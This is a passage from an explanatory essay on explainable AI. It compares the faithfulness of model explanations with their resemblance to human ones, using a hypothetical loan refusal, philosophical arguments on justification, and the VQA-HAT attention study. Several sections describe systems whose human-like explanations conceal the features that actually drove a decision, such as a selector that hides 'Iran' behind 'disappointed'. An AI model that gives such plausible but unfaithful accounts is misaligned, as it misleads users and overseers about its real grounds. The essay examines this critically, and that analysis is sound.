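# Human-generated and model-generated explanations: must a machine's explanation resemble a person's to justify a decision?

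## What it means for a machine to explain a decision as a person would

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large number of internal values to fit examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such a model may label a photograph, judge whether a claim is true or turn down a credit application. Nobody, including its makers, can read the reasons for an output directly off these values, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations to go with the outputs. An obvious way to judge a machine's explanation is to compare it with the one a person would give.

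Models often reach the same answers as people in different ways, which raised the question of whether human and model explanations should match. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier, which can rely on textures. Das and colleagues made the similarity measurable in 2016 by comparing the parts of a picture that people look at with the parts that neural networks weight most heavily.

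### Forms of explanation

A *human-generated explanation* is the grounds a person gives for a decision. A *model-generated explanation* is an account of a model's decision that comes from the model itself or from a method applied to it. The two can take the same forms, so they can be compared.

A person can explain a decision about a picture by outlining the regions that mattered, and a method can shade each region according to its effect on the model's output. A common way to explain a decision about a text is a highlight, a selection of words from the text itself. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives an example from a task about whether one sentence contradicts another. In one sentence a race dog runs on a track, and in the other the dog runs around his yard. The right answer is "contradiction". An annotator, a person who labels examples for researchers, can support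 that answer by marking words in the two sentences or by writing a new sentence, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The written explanation adds a fact that neither sentence contains, which a highlight cannot do. Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks, and people had marked or written the explanations in more than nine out of ten. Researchers use these explanations to train models and as a standard for judging what models produce.

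A list of factors is the natural way to explain a decision about somebody's file. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe many methods that produce such a list by fitting a simpler model to the complicated model's outputs, either over all cases or only near a single case, and reporting one weight for each feature, such as a person's age. Other methods return the most similar cases from the training data. Language models can also write sentences about their own answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text explanations from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer.

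Human-generated explanations also vary. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, sorts them into evidence, proximal mechanism and procedure. An underwriter, the employee who decides on loan applications, might point to three payslips (evidence), say that irregular pay leads to missed instalments (mechanism), or cite the rule she followed in the lending manual (procedure). Tan also doubts whether people can give valid explanations for every task, since explaining may take a deeper understanding than answering. A machine's explanation that resembles a human one therefore resembles the reasons people give, which may or may not be the ones that led to their decision.

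### An invented loan refusal

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and it refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. One applicant scores 0.81. An experienced underwriter who reads the same file would also refuse her because her income is unstable. She has had four employers in two years, and her monthly pay varies between 900 and 3,400 euros.

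The model instead reached 0.81 mainly because of the applicant's current account, which is less than fourteen months old, comes with paper statements and belongs to a branch on the far side of the city. In the training data, this combination was associated with missed payments. Each detail alone barely changes the score, but together they push it above the threshold. Income has little effect, since a steady salary would lower the score only to 0.79, whereas ordinary account details would lower it to 0.34.

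*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's decision. "Refused because of unstable income" is an unfaithful explanation of this refusal, even though the applicant's income is unstable. An explanation can be correct about the applicant but wrong about the model, so *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats factual correctness as a separate criterion.

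Researchers cannot see a model's grounds directly, so they test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the input. Sun describes two standard tests for highlighted text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the tester deletes the highlighted words. Sufficiency is whether the prediction stays the same when the tester keeps only those words. Much the same can be done with the loan file by replacing values with ordinary ones instead of deleting them. Comprehensiveness is then 0.81 − 0.79 = 0.02 for income and 0.81 − 0.34 = 0.47 for the account details. These tests are imperfect because a file or text with pieces missing may be unlike anything the model trained on.

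Any explanation that is less than the whole model leaves something out, so faithfulness is a matter of degree. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue this against researchers who treat faithfulness as all or nothing. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation fits the model would not need the explanation.

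*Resemblance* is how closely a model-generated explanation matches the one people give for the same decision. For regions, highlights and lists of factors it reduces to arithmetic. If H is the set of items that the person marked and M the set in the model-generated explanation, a common measure is intersection over union:

resemblance = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

Suppose the underwriter lists the number of employers, the swings in pay and a month without pay, and an explanation method lists the number of employers, the swings in pay and the age of the account. The lists share two of four distinct items, so resemblance is 0.5. This calculation doesn't use the model, so if the bank installed a different one and the method returned the same list, resemblance would still be 0.5.

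Faithfulness and resemblance can thus vary independently, and the loan example supplies a case for each combination.

| | Human-like: matches the underwriter's explanation | Not human-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Your income is unstable", from a different model that does rely on income | "Your account is new, has paper statements and belongs to a distant branch, and the combination raised your score" |
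| **Not faithful** | "Your income is unstable", from the bank's actual model | "You already owe too much", although debts affected neither the score nor the underwriter's view |

The bank would need a different model to get explanations that are both faithful and human-like. An explanation of its current model's decision can describe the model's grounds or repeat the underwriter's, but better explanation methods can't make it do both, because the grounds are different.

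Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are human-like but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Language models may be especially prone to giving such explanations. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that training on vast amounts of human writing rewards answers that sound like a person's but does not reward faithfulness.

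### Why plausibility is not resemblance

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. Much of the literature measures it by resemblance to human explanations, and some of it comes close to defining it that way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, illustrates the idea with a model that focuses on "what a human would focus on". *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) distinguishes a broad sense, in which people judge an explanation, from a narrow sense, in which a program computes its similarity to explanations that people supplied beforehand. Computing similarity takes fewer resources than asking people to judge, so it is more common. A survey cited in the paper found 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively. Of these, 68 used plausibility,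 more than used any other criterion.

Judging a machine's explanation by its overlap with a person's can understate or overstate how convincing it is. "You already owe too much" has no overlap with the underwriter's list, yet the applicant may find it entirely convincing. The same problem arises in real datasets, because there are often several good ways to highlight a text. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that scoring against a dataset with only one explanation per example will unfairly penalise plausible explanations that differ from it. If the underwriter had written only "weak file, decline", a model that generated those words would match her perfectly but convince hardly anyone outside the bank.

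Plausibility also depends on the reader. The applicant, the underwriter and a regulator may disagree about how convincing an explanation is, even though its overlap with the underwriter's list is 0.5 whoever reads it. Resemblance is at best a proxy for plausibility, and it is a better proxy when people closely agree on the reasons for an answer.

### Four purposes

People want explanations for different purposes, and resemblance to a human explanation may serve one purpose but not another. Whether a machine's explanation must resemble a person's is therefore four questions, one for each purpose: convincing people, letting them predict the model's behavior, helping them catch its errors, and justifying the decision.

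The case for making a machine's explanation resemble a person's looks easiest to make when the purpose is to convince people, but that purpose also needs the most scrutiny. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, Miller (2017) observes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading her that the decision is correct may matter more than conveying its true cause. By that standard, "your income is unstable" would serve the bank well even if it were not the real reason. The system's owner and the person who asked then want different things. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) regard this mismatch as an ethical problem, because the person receiving the explanation wants to understand the decision, whether or not it is correct. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller,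 Hoffman and colleagues (2019) accept persuasion as a goal of explanation, but only when it results from understanding how the system works and what mistakes it can make.

*Simulatability* is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict what the model will do on other inputs. To measure it, an experimenter might show a loan officer a batch of old files with the model's decisions and explanations, ask her to predict its decisions on new files, and compare her with a colleague who saw the same batch without the explanations. The comparison is essential because anyone who is good at lending will guess many of a good model's decisions without explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) warn that language models used in place of the human predictors can also guess decisions without relying on the explanations.

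In the loan example, an officer who believes that the model relies on unstable income will predict its decisions correctly when unstable pay and the odd account details occur together. She will predict wrongly for an applicant with a steady salary, a new account, paper statements and a distant branch. An unfaithful explanation can therefore help with prediction, but only where the human grounds and the model's grounds occur together. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee simulatability, because a printout of every internal value would describe the model exactly but wouldn't help a loan officer predict its decisions.

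Catching errors includes catching bad grounds for an acceptable output. The model's refusal in the example matches the underwriter's, so someone who checked only outcomes would notice nothing wrong. An explanation that names the account details exposes the fault because no underwriter would have given it, whereas "unstable income" conceals it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a highlight can help a developer tell whether the model used the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. A loan officer deciding one application needs only to know when to overrule the model. Accepting the model's output when it is wrong is called *over-reliance*, and an explanation can make it more or less likely.

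*Justification* means giving good reasons for a decision, whether or not they caused it. Miller makes the same distinction: a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the decision was made. Usage varies, however. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) notes that some researchers treat "justification" as a synonym for "explanation" while others keep the two apart. In a legal setting, *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, which must also show that the decision was "right" and "just". Philosophers make a related distinction between motivating reasons, which moved the decider, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the decision.

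Unstable income is a reason to refuse the loan, but the refusal came from the account details instead, and nobody at the bank could say why paper statements should count against a borrower. Mueller and colleagues report a relevant remark by the computer scientist Ed Felten that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how it fits with a legal or moral code. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that people in the applicant's position also have practical questions, such as whether the system is treating them fairly and what they could do differently next time. If she acted on the underwriter's explanation, she would find a steadier job, but the model would score her at 0.79 and refuse her again.

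## Philosophical arguments: explaining a decision and justifying it

The bank in the loan example could still defend its refusal by pointing to the applicant's unstable income, even though the model hardly used it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that a person affected by an automated decision needs such a defence more than an account of how the model works. On their view, the question of whether a machine's explanation must resemble a person's hardly arises, because people supply the justification without relying on the model's own grounds.

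### Justification without explanation

The argument starts with an objection to existing methods such as the well-known LIME, which fits a simpler model near a single case. For a loan applicant called Steve, LIME's linear model gives the same answer as the bank's model, and its weights serve as the explanation, for instance that Steve would have got the loan if his income had been a certain percentage higher. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights from the same bank model, because a linear model can match a curved one near a single point but not everywhere.

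SHAP, the other leading method, divides a prediction among the inputs the way game theorists divide a shared cost among players. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a taxi. If Alice calls the taxi, her good rating gets her a fare of 10 dollars, and Bob adds 10 when he joins. If Bob calls, he pays 15 and Alice adds 5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of (10 + 5)/2 = 7.50 dollars and Bob a share of (10 + 15)/2 = 12.50. The shares add up to the total of 20, but they are one way of splitting the bill and do not describe anything the taxi company did. Similarly, SHAP's shares add up to the model's output but do not show the steps that led to it.

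Babic and colleagues conclude that these methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. They then ask whether motivating reasons are worth having. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason fully explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk, and John knew this.

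Understanding how a system works can reduce trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent program that allocates organs by fair criteria, except that it marks down any patient who drives a red sports car. By contrast, patients have trusted paracetamol for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them, even though researchers still do not fully know how it relieves pain.

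The main analogy comes from the courts. An American federal appeals judge generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but the suspicion has no legal weight. Several lines of legal reasoning can lead to the same ruling, and the trial judge may not know what actually led him to his. If he has ruled that "navigable waters" in the Clean Water Act include wetlands, she assesses the arguments about rivers, shipping and what the drafters intended, regardless of his private feelings about wetlands.

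Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. An explanation of a decision should supply the reasons that moved the decider.
2. Current methods cannot supply such reasons for complex models.
3. Deciders owe the people affected a justification, and a justification needs only normative reasons.
4. People can supply normative reasons without knowing how the model reached its output.
5. A reliable model whose decisions people can justify therefore deserves trust, even if nobody can explain it.

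The second step has an exception, since some models are simple enough to read directly. Babic and colleagues favour such models where they perform well enough, but doubt that they can replace the large models used for images, text or medical records.

Babic and colleagues apply the argument to a patient called Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Tom could not learn from a list of LIME weights what determined the algorithm's ranking or why his place is fair. A justification would set out how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and how many years of healthy life he would gain compared with the other patients. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race and religion, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues think people should do this moral reasoning themselves and not hand it to software.

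They then consider an extreme version of the case. The queue holds 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health. Every white patient is ahead of every Black patient, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. It is hard to see how the outcome could justify his place. But Babic and colleagues say that if officials had drawn the order by lot, one could argue that the result was fair despite its racial pattern. They take no general position on whether a justification should be based on the process, the outcome or both, and expect the answer to vary by field.

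If, as conceded, the same list can be fair or unfair depending on how it was made, Tom needs to know how it was made. He also has good reason not to take an official's word for it, because a fair lottery would put all 50 white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws.

### When good reasons hide bad ones

Babic and colleagues mention in a footnote that a trial judge's motive would matter to an appeal court if there were evidence that the judge had taken a bribe. They treat this as an extreme exception, but the bribe matters for a more general reason, which is that the losing side was entitled to a judge who decided the case on its merits. The judgment would be defective even if the bribed judge wrote a faultless opinion and the losing side deserved to lose. Every normative reason in the opinion would still be as good as it was before the bribe came to light.

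So a decision can be *supportable* without being *properly made*. It is supportable if good reasons favour it on the facts, and properly made if the decider reached it on permitted grounds and by a permitted process. An appeal court can usually confine itself to the stated reasons because other rules protect the way judges reach decisions. Judges have to disclose their interests and withdraw from cases in which they have a stake. A model has no equivalent safeguard until someone has investigated what influences its outputs.

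Suppose the bank in the loan example forbids its staff to count a branch's location against anyone, because location is correlated with neighbourhood, and neighbourhood with ethnicity. The refusal is supportable because the applicant's income is unstable, but it was not properly made, because the distant branch helped push her score over the threshold. A letter that cites only her unstable income gives her a good reason for the refusal, but it keeps her from learning that the branch's location also counted, which she could have complained about.

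Babic and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers can give false justifications. They reply that demanding a justification still checks power, because it forces the decision-maker to say something that others can attack. This works well when the false reason is a bad one but does little when it is a good one, as it is here.

One of their other examples suggests that justification depends on knowledge of causes after all. During an outbreak of flu, a health service decides to treat the sickest patients first and later notices that it has turned away Black patients four times as often as white ones. If the white patients were sicker, the policy is still justified. If the service's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients, it may not be. The ratio is the same in both cases, so the service has to find out why its measure gives the scores it does. That is an explanation, though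 a less detailed one than a description of a model's internal values.

A defender of the argument could reply that the bank needs to justify the model's whole pattern of decisions. The bank would then have to answer for every refusal, including refusals of people with steady salaries, new accounts and paper statements at the distant branch. It would find no good reason for those, and it could discover the problem without examining the model's internal workings. This position is stronger than defending single decisions, and much useful auditing works this way, but auditors find the patterns they think to look for. If 1,000 people apply at the distant branch, ten of them might have the combination of account details that leads to refusal. If the bank refuses all ten along with 10 per cent of the rest, the branch's refusal rate is (10 + 99)/1,000, or 10.9 per cent, against 10 per cent elsewhere.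 Most auditors would put the gap down to chance, although a faithful explanation of any one of the ten refusals would have included the combination.

Only a weaker form of the third step survives the test. Deciders owe people a justification, and an explanation, however faithful, won't provide one. But a justification that covers only the outcome doesn't address whether the decision was made properly, which depends partly on the real grounds for it.

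### What people infer from an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg raise the same worry about a judge who trusts a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a risk score. They call this possibly the worst case, since the explanation's accuracy has legal consequences. Suppose an explanation attributes a defendant's high score to missed court dates. The judge knows that the defendant was in hospital on those dates, so she discounts the score. If the score actually came from the defendant's age, she has corrected for a factor that didn't affect it. She would have been more wary if she had been given an absurd explanation or none at all.

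The explanation does harm when the judge reads it as a report on how the score was produced. She could use the same explanation harmlessly as a list of points to consider for herself, because she would then be making the decision and her own reasons would be the ones open to appeal.

An unfaithful explanation can still help people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with meaningful highlights and reject the others, so they make better decisions, even though no highlight shows what the model relied on. They use the example to show that better performance by users does not prove an explanation is faithful. It also separates two purposes of explanation, because these highlights would work very well for catching errors but could not justify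 a decision.

In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a true statement about a model can mislead, because people read intentions into what they see. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as having emotions and purposes. Likewise, someone who sees a few highlighted words under a model's answer will suppose that the model picked out the important words and then decided on its answer.

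Some text classifiers seem to work this way. A selector picks words from the text, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. Researchers accepted the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg use a fictional film review to show how this can go wrong. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The system wrongly labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed". But the label depends on "Iran", which was associated with negative reviews in the training data, and replacing that word with "Hawaii" changes the label. The selector reaches the negative label from "Iran" and then passes on "disappointed", which leads the predictor to choose the same label.

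Everything the system reports is true, since the predictor did see only "disappointed". But a reader will conclude that the model misjudged that word, when it had reacted to the name of a country. As in the bribed judge's opinion, a respectable reason hides a disreputable cause. Here the pressure to resemble human explanations produced the concealment, because the imagined designers had trained the selector to mimic the highlights that people provide, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for a bad review.

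Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for hidden signals in real systems. They trained a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words, not the words themselves. On news stories sorted into four topics, the classifier was right 35 to 42 per cent of the time, depending on the system, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the positions. However, nothing in the design stopped them from doing so.

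They conclude that an explanation should accurately describe what caused the decision, and that the system should behave as people who see the explanation will assume it does. They propose that the model first classify the whole text. The selector then looks for words that produce the same label on their own, and the system checks that they do. Such a highlight is accurately presented as only supporting a decision already made, which is close to the justification after the fact that Babic and colleagues defend. It also has the same weakness. "Disappointed" would pass the check if the word alone produced a negative label, whatever part "Iran" had played in the decision, so the highlight could mislead a reader who doesn't know how little it is meant to show.

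### Is it a double standard?

The objections so far assume that people's reasons are closer to the causes of their decisions than a machine's are. Psychologists have long doubted this. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't directly observe what caused their choices and instead infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Experiments on "choice blindness" demonstrate this. In one, described in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022), Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenters then used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had not chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had never made.

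The same is true of lending. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) quote a researcher who says that human credit checks depend heavily on the first few seconds and on how much the checker likes the applicant, so that a well-groomed person does better than a dishevelled one. The underwriter who wrote "unstable income" may have been reacting to the applicant's appearance.

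If people's explanations are so unreliable, it may be unfair to demand faithful ones from machines. Hill attacks this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, setting it out as two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human deciders. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent. The argument needs both premises, and critics have attacked each one.

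Zerilli and colleagues want machines to be explained at the level at which people normally justify what they do. After months of thought about a career or a house, a person will usually explain the choice in a few sentences, in which one factor out of three or four turns out to be decisive. Official decisions have much the same form. Nobody asks for an account of the brain processes. To describe this level, Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting its behaviour on that basis. The usual example is a chess computer, whose next move is far easier to predict by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by tracing the current through its circuits.

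Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, makes the standard more exact by arguing that an explanation is often enough to assess a decision if it is brief and predicts what the system will do. Brevity matters because detail can obscure the reasons for a decision. A town council that bans tall buildings could publish brain scans of its members from the days before the vote, but residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that swayed the majority. Zerilli's machine example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the picture. The explanation "There was snow, so I concluded it was a wolf" is brief, has the form of a human reason, and is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

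This position is stricter than the argument from human weakness suggests. The husky explanation works because it is true of the model. An explanation that cited the shape of the animal's ears would sound more like a zoologist's but would hide the fault. Zerilli says that calling an action justified requires knowing that the cited factors actually influenced it, and he uses prediction as the test. "Unstable income" fails this test in the loan example because it predicts the wrong decision for applicants who have steady salaries but the same account details. Unlike Zerilli, Babic and colleagues could accept an explanation with no predictive value, as long as it contained good reasons.

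Prediction is an imperfect test, however. Zerilli considers a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores well, and he considers it valuable for that reason, although he grants that it would be misleading. This is a serious problem for justification, because the explanation would attribute the scores to a factor the model did not use. Zerilli also argues that a machine's explanations should predict its behaviour at least as well as people's reasons predict theirs, but he concedes that it may be impossible to measure how well people's reasons do so. Peters knew of no study that had compared the two.

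Zerilli also allows for exceptions. A reviewer may sometimes have a brief, accurate explanation of a decision but lack the background knowledge to judge whether the decision was good. One model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, which looked absurd until someone considered that hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively. Malfunctions may also require close study of how a system works.

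*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard, starting from malfunctions. It discusses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's software relied heavily on a single sensor to measure the plane's angle, and when the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires would be that the software believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. That explanation is brief and correct, but it omits the crucial fact that the engineers had let one faulty sensor bring down an aircraft. Investigators had to look at the design to learn that.

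Since Zerilli accepts that malfunctions need deeper study, the dispute is really about systems that work as intended. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that for some of these there is no human-style reason to give. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures from the values of 1,200 pixels and depends on an internal quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. No belief about legs or fur corresponds to this quantity. A method that translated it into one would be approximating, and nobody could check how good the approximation was. Whether real networks are like this is an empirical matter that varies from model to model. The husky classifier turned out to rely on something with an ordinary name.

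Their other argument is about responsibility and does not depend on how opaque models are. People design algorithms and can change them, but they did not design the underwriter's brain and cannot rewire it. Greater control brings greater responsibility, so the designers should meet a higher standard by default, though serious enough drawbacks could outweigh this requirement. Günther and Kasirzadeh add in a note that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection.

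The bank can also run the same file through its model a thousand times, changing one entry at a time to see what moves the score. It cannot do this with the underwriter, who would remember the file. The evidence that people misreport their reasons is a good argument against relying on self-report, from people or from machines, but it gives little reason to avoid better evidence where that is available.

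Hill objects to the second premise. He grants that people and machines may be equally opaque but says that their opacity differs in kind. He argues that human thought developed slowly, in similar surroundings, and that its hidden workings are fairly stable, uniform and safe, whereas AI systems develop quickly, from different data and towards different goals. A prejudiced official will discriminate in ways that others have learned to expect, but a model's discrimination may take new forms and be hidden in new ways. Hill probably overstates how uniform people are. Babic and colleagues cite research on "noise", the unexplained variation between human judgements. But Hill's comparison requires only that people be more predictable than models, and the loan example is a fair illustration. A supervisor would know to watch for an underwriter who dislikes scruffy applicants, but would be unlikely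 to think of watching for one who dislikes paper statements.

Peters attacks the first premise using the same experiments that seemed to support it. When the experimenters later showed people the two faces again, those who had explained a choice they never made went on choosing the face they had given reasons for. In another study people rated political statements, and false feedback led some of them to defend the opposite of their own view. The change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. Peters takes this as evidence that giving a reason is partly a commitment. A person who says "I refused her because her income was unstable" has told others what to expect of him, and they will complain if he accepts a similar applicant the next day. His explanation can therefore become true of his later decisions even if it was false about this one.

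The explanation programs that Peters discusses have no such effect. LIME explains a model's predictions without changing the model. If a program attributes a model's prediction of reoffending to the prisoner's age when the model in fact used ethnicity, the explanation will remain wrong unless a programmer notices the error. Whether a language model's stated reasons constrain its later answers is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

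Peters's account helps to explain why an appeal court can ignore motives. A judge's published reasons constrain her in later cases, so they are useful to the legal system even when they misdescribe how she reached her decision. The evidence does not fully support the account, however. The follow-up studies show that people stick to a choice or an opinion they have defended, not that the reasons they gave now govern what they do. Peters also infers from the rarity of complaints about inconsistency that people's reasons are generally reliable. But complaints may be rare because few people can compare one decision with the next; a loan applicant, for example, sees only her own file.

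### Resemblance in form and in content

An explanation can resemble a person's in several ways, though much of this debate treats the resemblance as a single thing. In a survey of research on everyday explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg draw on, Miller finds that people's explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

A *contrastive* explanation gives the reason one thing happened rather than another. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Speakers often leave the alternative, which philosophers call the foil, unstated, so the listener has to infer it from context.

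Explanations are *selective* because the full list of causes would be endless. A foil narrows the list to the causes that made the difference. Explanations are also *social* because one person gives them to another, who already knows some things and wants to know others. A listener who hears "because he was thirsty" understands not only a chain of causes but also that Elmo had a need and a purpose.

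All three features concern the form of an explanation, not which considerations it cites. The bank could tell its applicant: "We would have accepted someone with your income and an ordinary account, but we refused you because your account is new, has paper statements and belongs to a distant branch." This has the form of a human explanation because it is short, names a contrast and uses words she knows, but its content is nothing like the underwriter's. Conversely, a table of 200 weights in which income had the largest would agree with the underwriter in content, but no one would explain a decision to an applicant that way.

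Jacovi and Goldberg give a real example of an explanation that has a human form but content no person would offer. A model had filed a news story about a flaw in Siemens mobile phones under science and technology, although it belonged under business. They asked the contrastive question, why technology rather than business, and searched for the smallest set of words that made the difference. The model would have filed the story correctly if the headline had been removed, but keeping any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" and "Users" was enough to make it choose technology. An editor would have cited the story's main subject, never the word "Users". A developer who wants to repair the model would find the model's explanation more useful than the editor's.

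It is therefore much easier to make a machine's explanation resemble a person's in form than in content. Designers can make an explanation brief and contrastive without making it false, but an explanation that truthfully gave the underwriter's grounds would require a different model. Contrast can even expose a false explanation. Suppose the applicant asks why the bank refused her but accepted her brother, who changes jobs as often as she does. "Unstable income" cannot explain the difference, because it is true of them both, but the account details can.

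A short, selective explanation has drawbacks, however. Whoever chooses what to include may leave out what is embarrassing, as the selector did with "Iran". Zerilli also points out that when many features contribute about equally to a decision, a list of two or three will predict the model's output badly, and the complete list will be too long to understand.

Phrasing an explanation as a person would also leads people to expect more than it contains. Peters notes that a patient accepts a doctor's reason for a prescription partly because she assumes that the doctor will stand by it with the next patient. She may extend the same trust to a program whose output is phrased like the doctor's, though nothing binds the program to the reason in its output. He recommends telling people that this commitment is missing, but recognizes that the warning could make them distrust systems that are usually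 right.

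## Do people and networks look at the same parts of a picture? The study by Das and colleagues

A person and a network can both rate how important each region of an image is, so we can directly compare the content of their explanations. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, asked whether networks that answer questions about photographs give most weight to the regions that people would choose. They found some agreement between networks and people, but much less than between one person and another.

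In visual question answering, a system receives a photograph and a question in ordinary language and must answer it. Different questions require looking at different parts of the picture. In one photograph of a racket game, people marked the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the area around the player and racket when asked "Which game is being played?"

Many networks that answer questions about pictures contain an attention mechanism. The network divides the picture into a grid of cells and computes a list of numbers that describes each cell. It then uses the question to give every cell a weight, and computes its answer from the weighted sum of the descriptions. An attention map is a picture of those weights. Training adjusts the network only to improve its answers, without specifying which cells should get high weights. Das and colleagues call it "simply fortuitous" that some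 of the maps make sense to people.

### How people made their maps

Eye trackers can record where people look, but they are expensive to use on a large scale. Das and colleagues instead recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. A worker saw a question and a blurred photograph, which gave her a rough impression of the scene so she could choose sensibly where to start. She then rubbed the mouse over the parts she wanted to sharpen, and repeated strokes made a region sharper. The record of her strokes became her attention map.

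Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In the first, the worker saw only the blurred photograph and the question, and typed an answer. These maps were often incomplete because she couldn't tell when she had seen enough. If the question was how many players were visible, she might uncover two, answer "two" and never find the third. In the second version, she also saw the correct answer and was told to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. The third version added the original, sharp photograph. This gave her the most information, but she had to imagine what a person without the original would need, which proved confusing.

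To choose between the versions, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened photographs to a second group of people and asked them the questions. This group answered 75.2 per cent correctly with photographs from the first version, 78.7 per cent with those from the second and 71.2 per cent with those from the third. People answered 80.0 per cent correctly with the original photographs, only 1.3 percentage points more than with the second version, which Das and colleagues adopted.

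The check included no photographs that were blurred all over. People can guess some answers from a blurred scene, or from the question alone, so the 78.7 per cent doesn't show how much the sharpened regions contributed. But the choice of regions clearly made a difference, since the second and third versions were 7.5 points apart.

About 800 workers completed some 20,000 tasks. They produced maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions in the public VQA dataset, and for 1,374 of the 121,512 validation questions, which researchers keep apart for testing. Das and colleagues published the maps as the VQA-HAT dataset (HAT stands for "human attention"). *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) points out that the maps contain some noise, because workers can sharpen regions that turn out to be irrelevant. Paying by the task probably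 limited this noise, since it gave workers a reason to finish quickly and sharpen little.

### Comparing two maps by rank

Das and colleagues scaled every map to a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 cells. They ranked the cells from the highest weight to the lowest and calculated the correlation between the person's ranks and the network's. They used ranks because a designer can make a network's weights more concentrated or more even by changing one setting, without changing their order. They print no formula, but the procedure they describe gives Spearman's coefficient, which for lists without ties is

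ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of cells and d is the difference between a cell's two ranks. The coefficient is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with only five regions, for the question "What colour is the cat?" Each entry gives the weight, with the rank in brackets.

| Region | Person | Network A | Network B |
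|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 (1) | 0.90 (1) | 0.04 (2) |
| Sofa | 0.04 (2) | 0.01 (5) | 0.90 (1) |
| Rug | 0.03 (3) | 0.02 (4) | 0.03 (3) |
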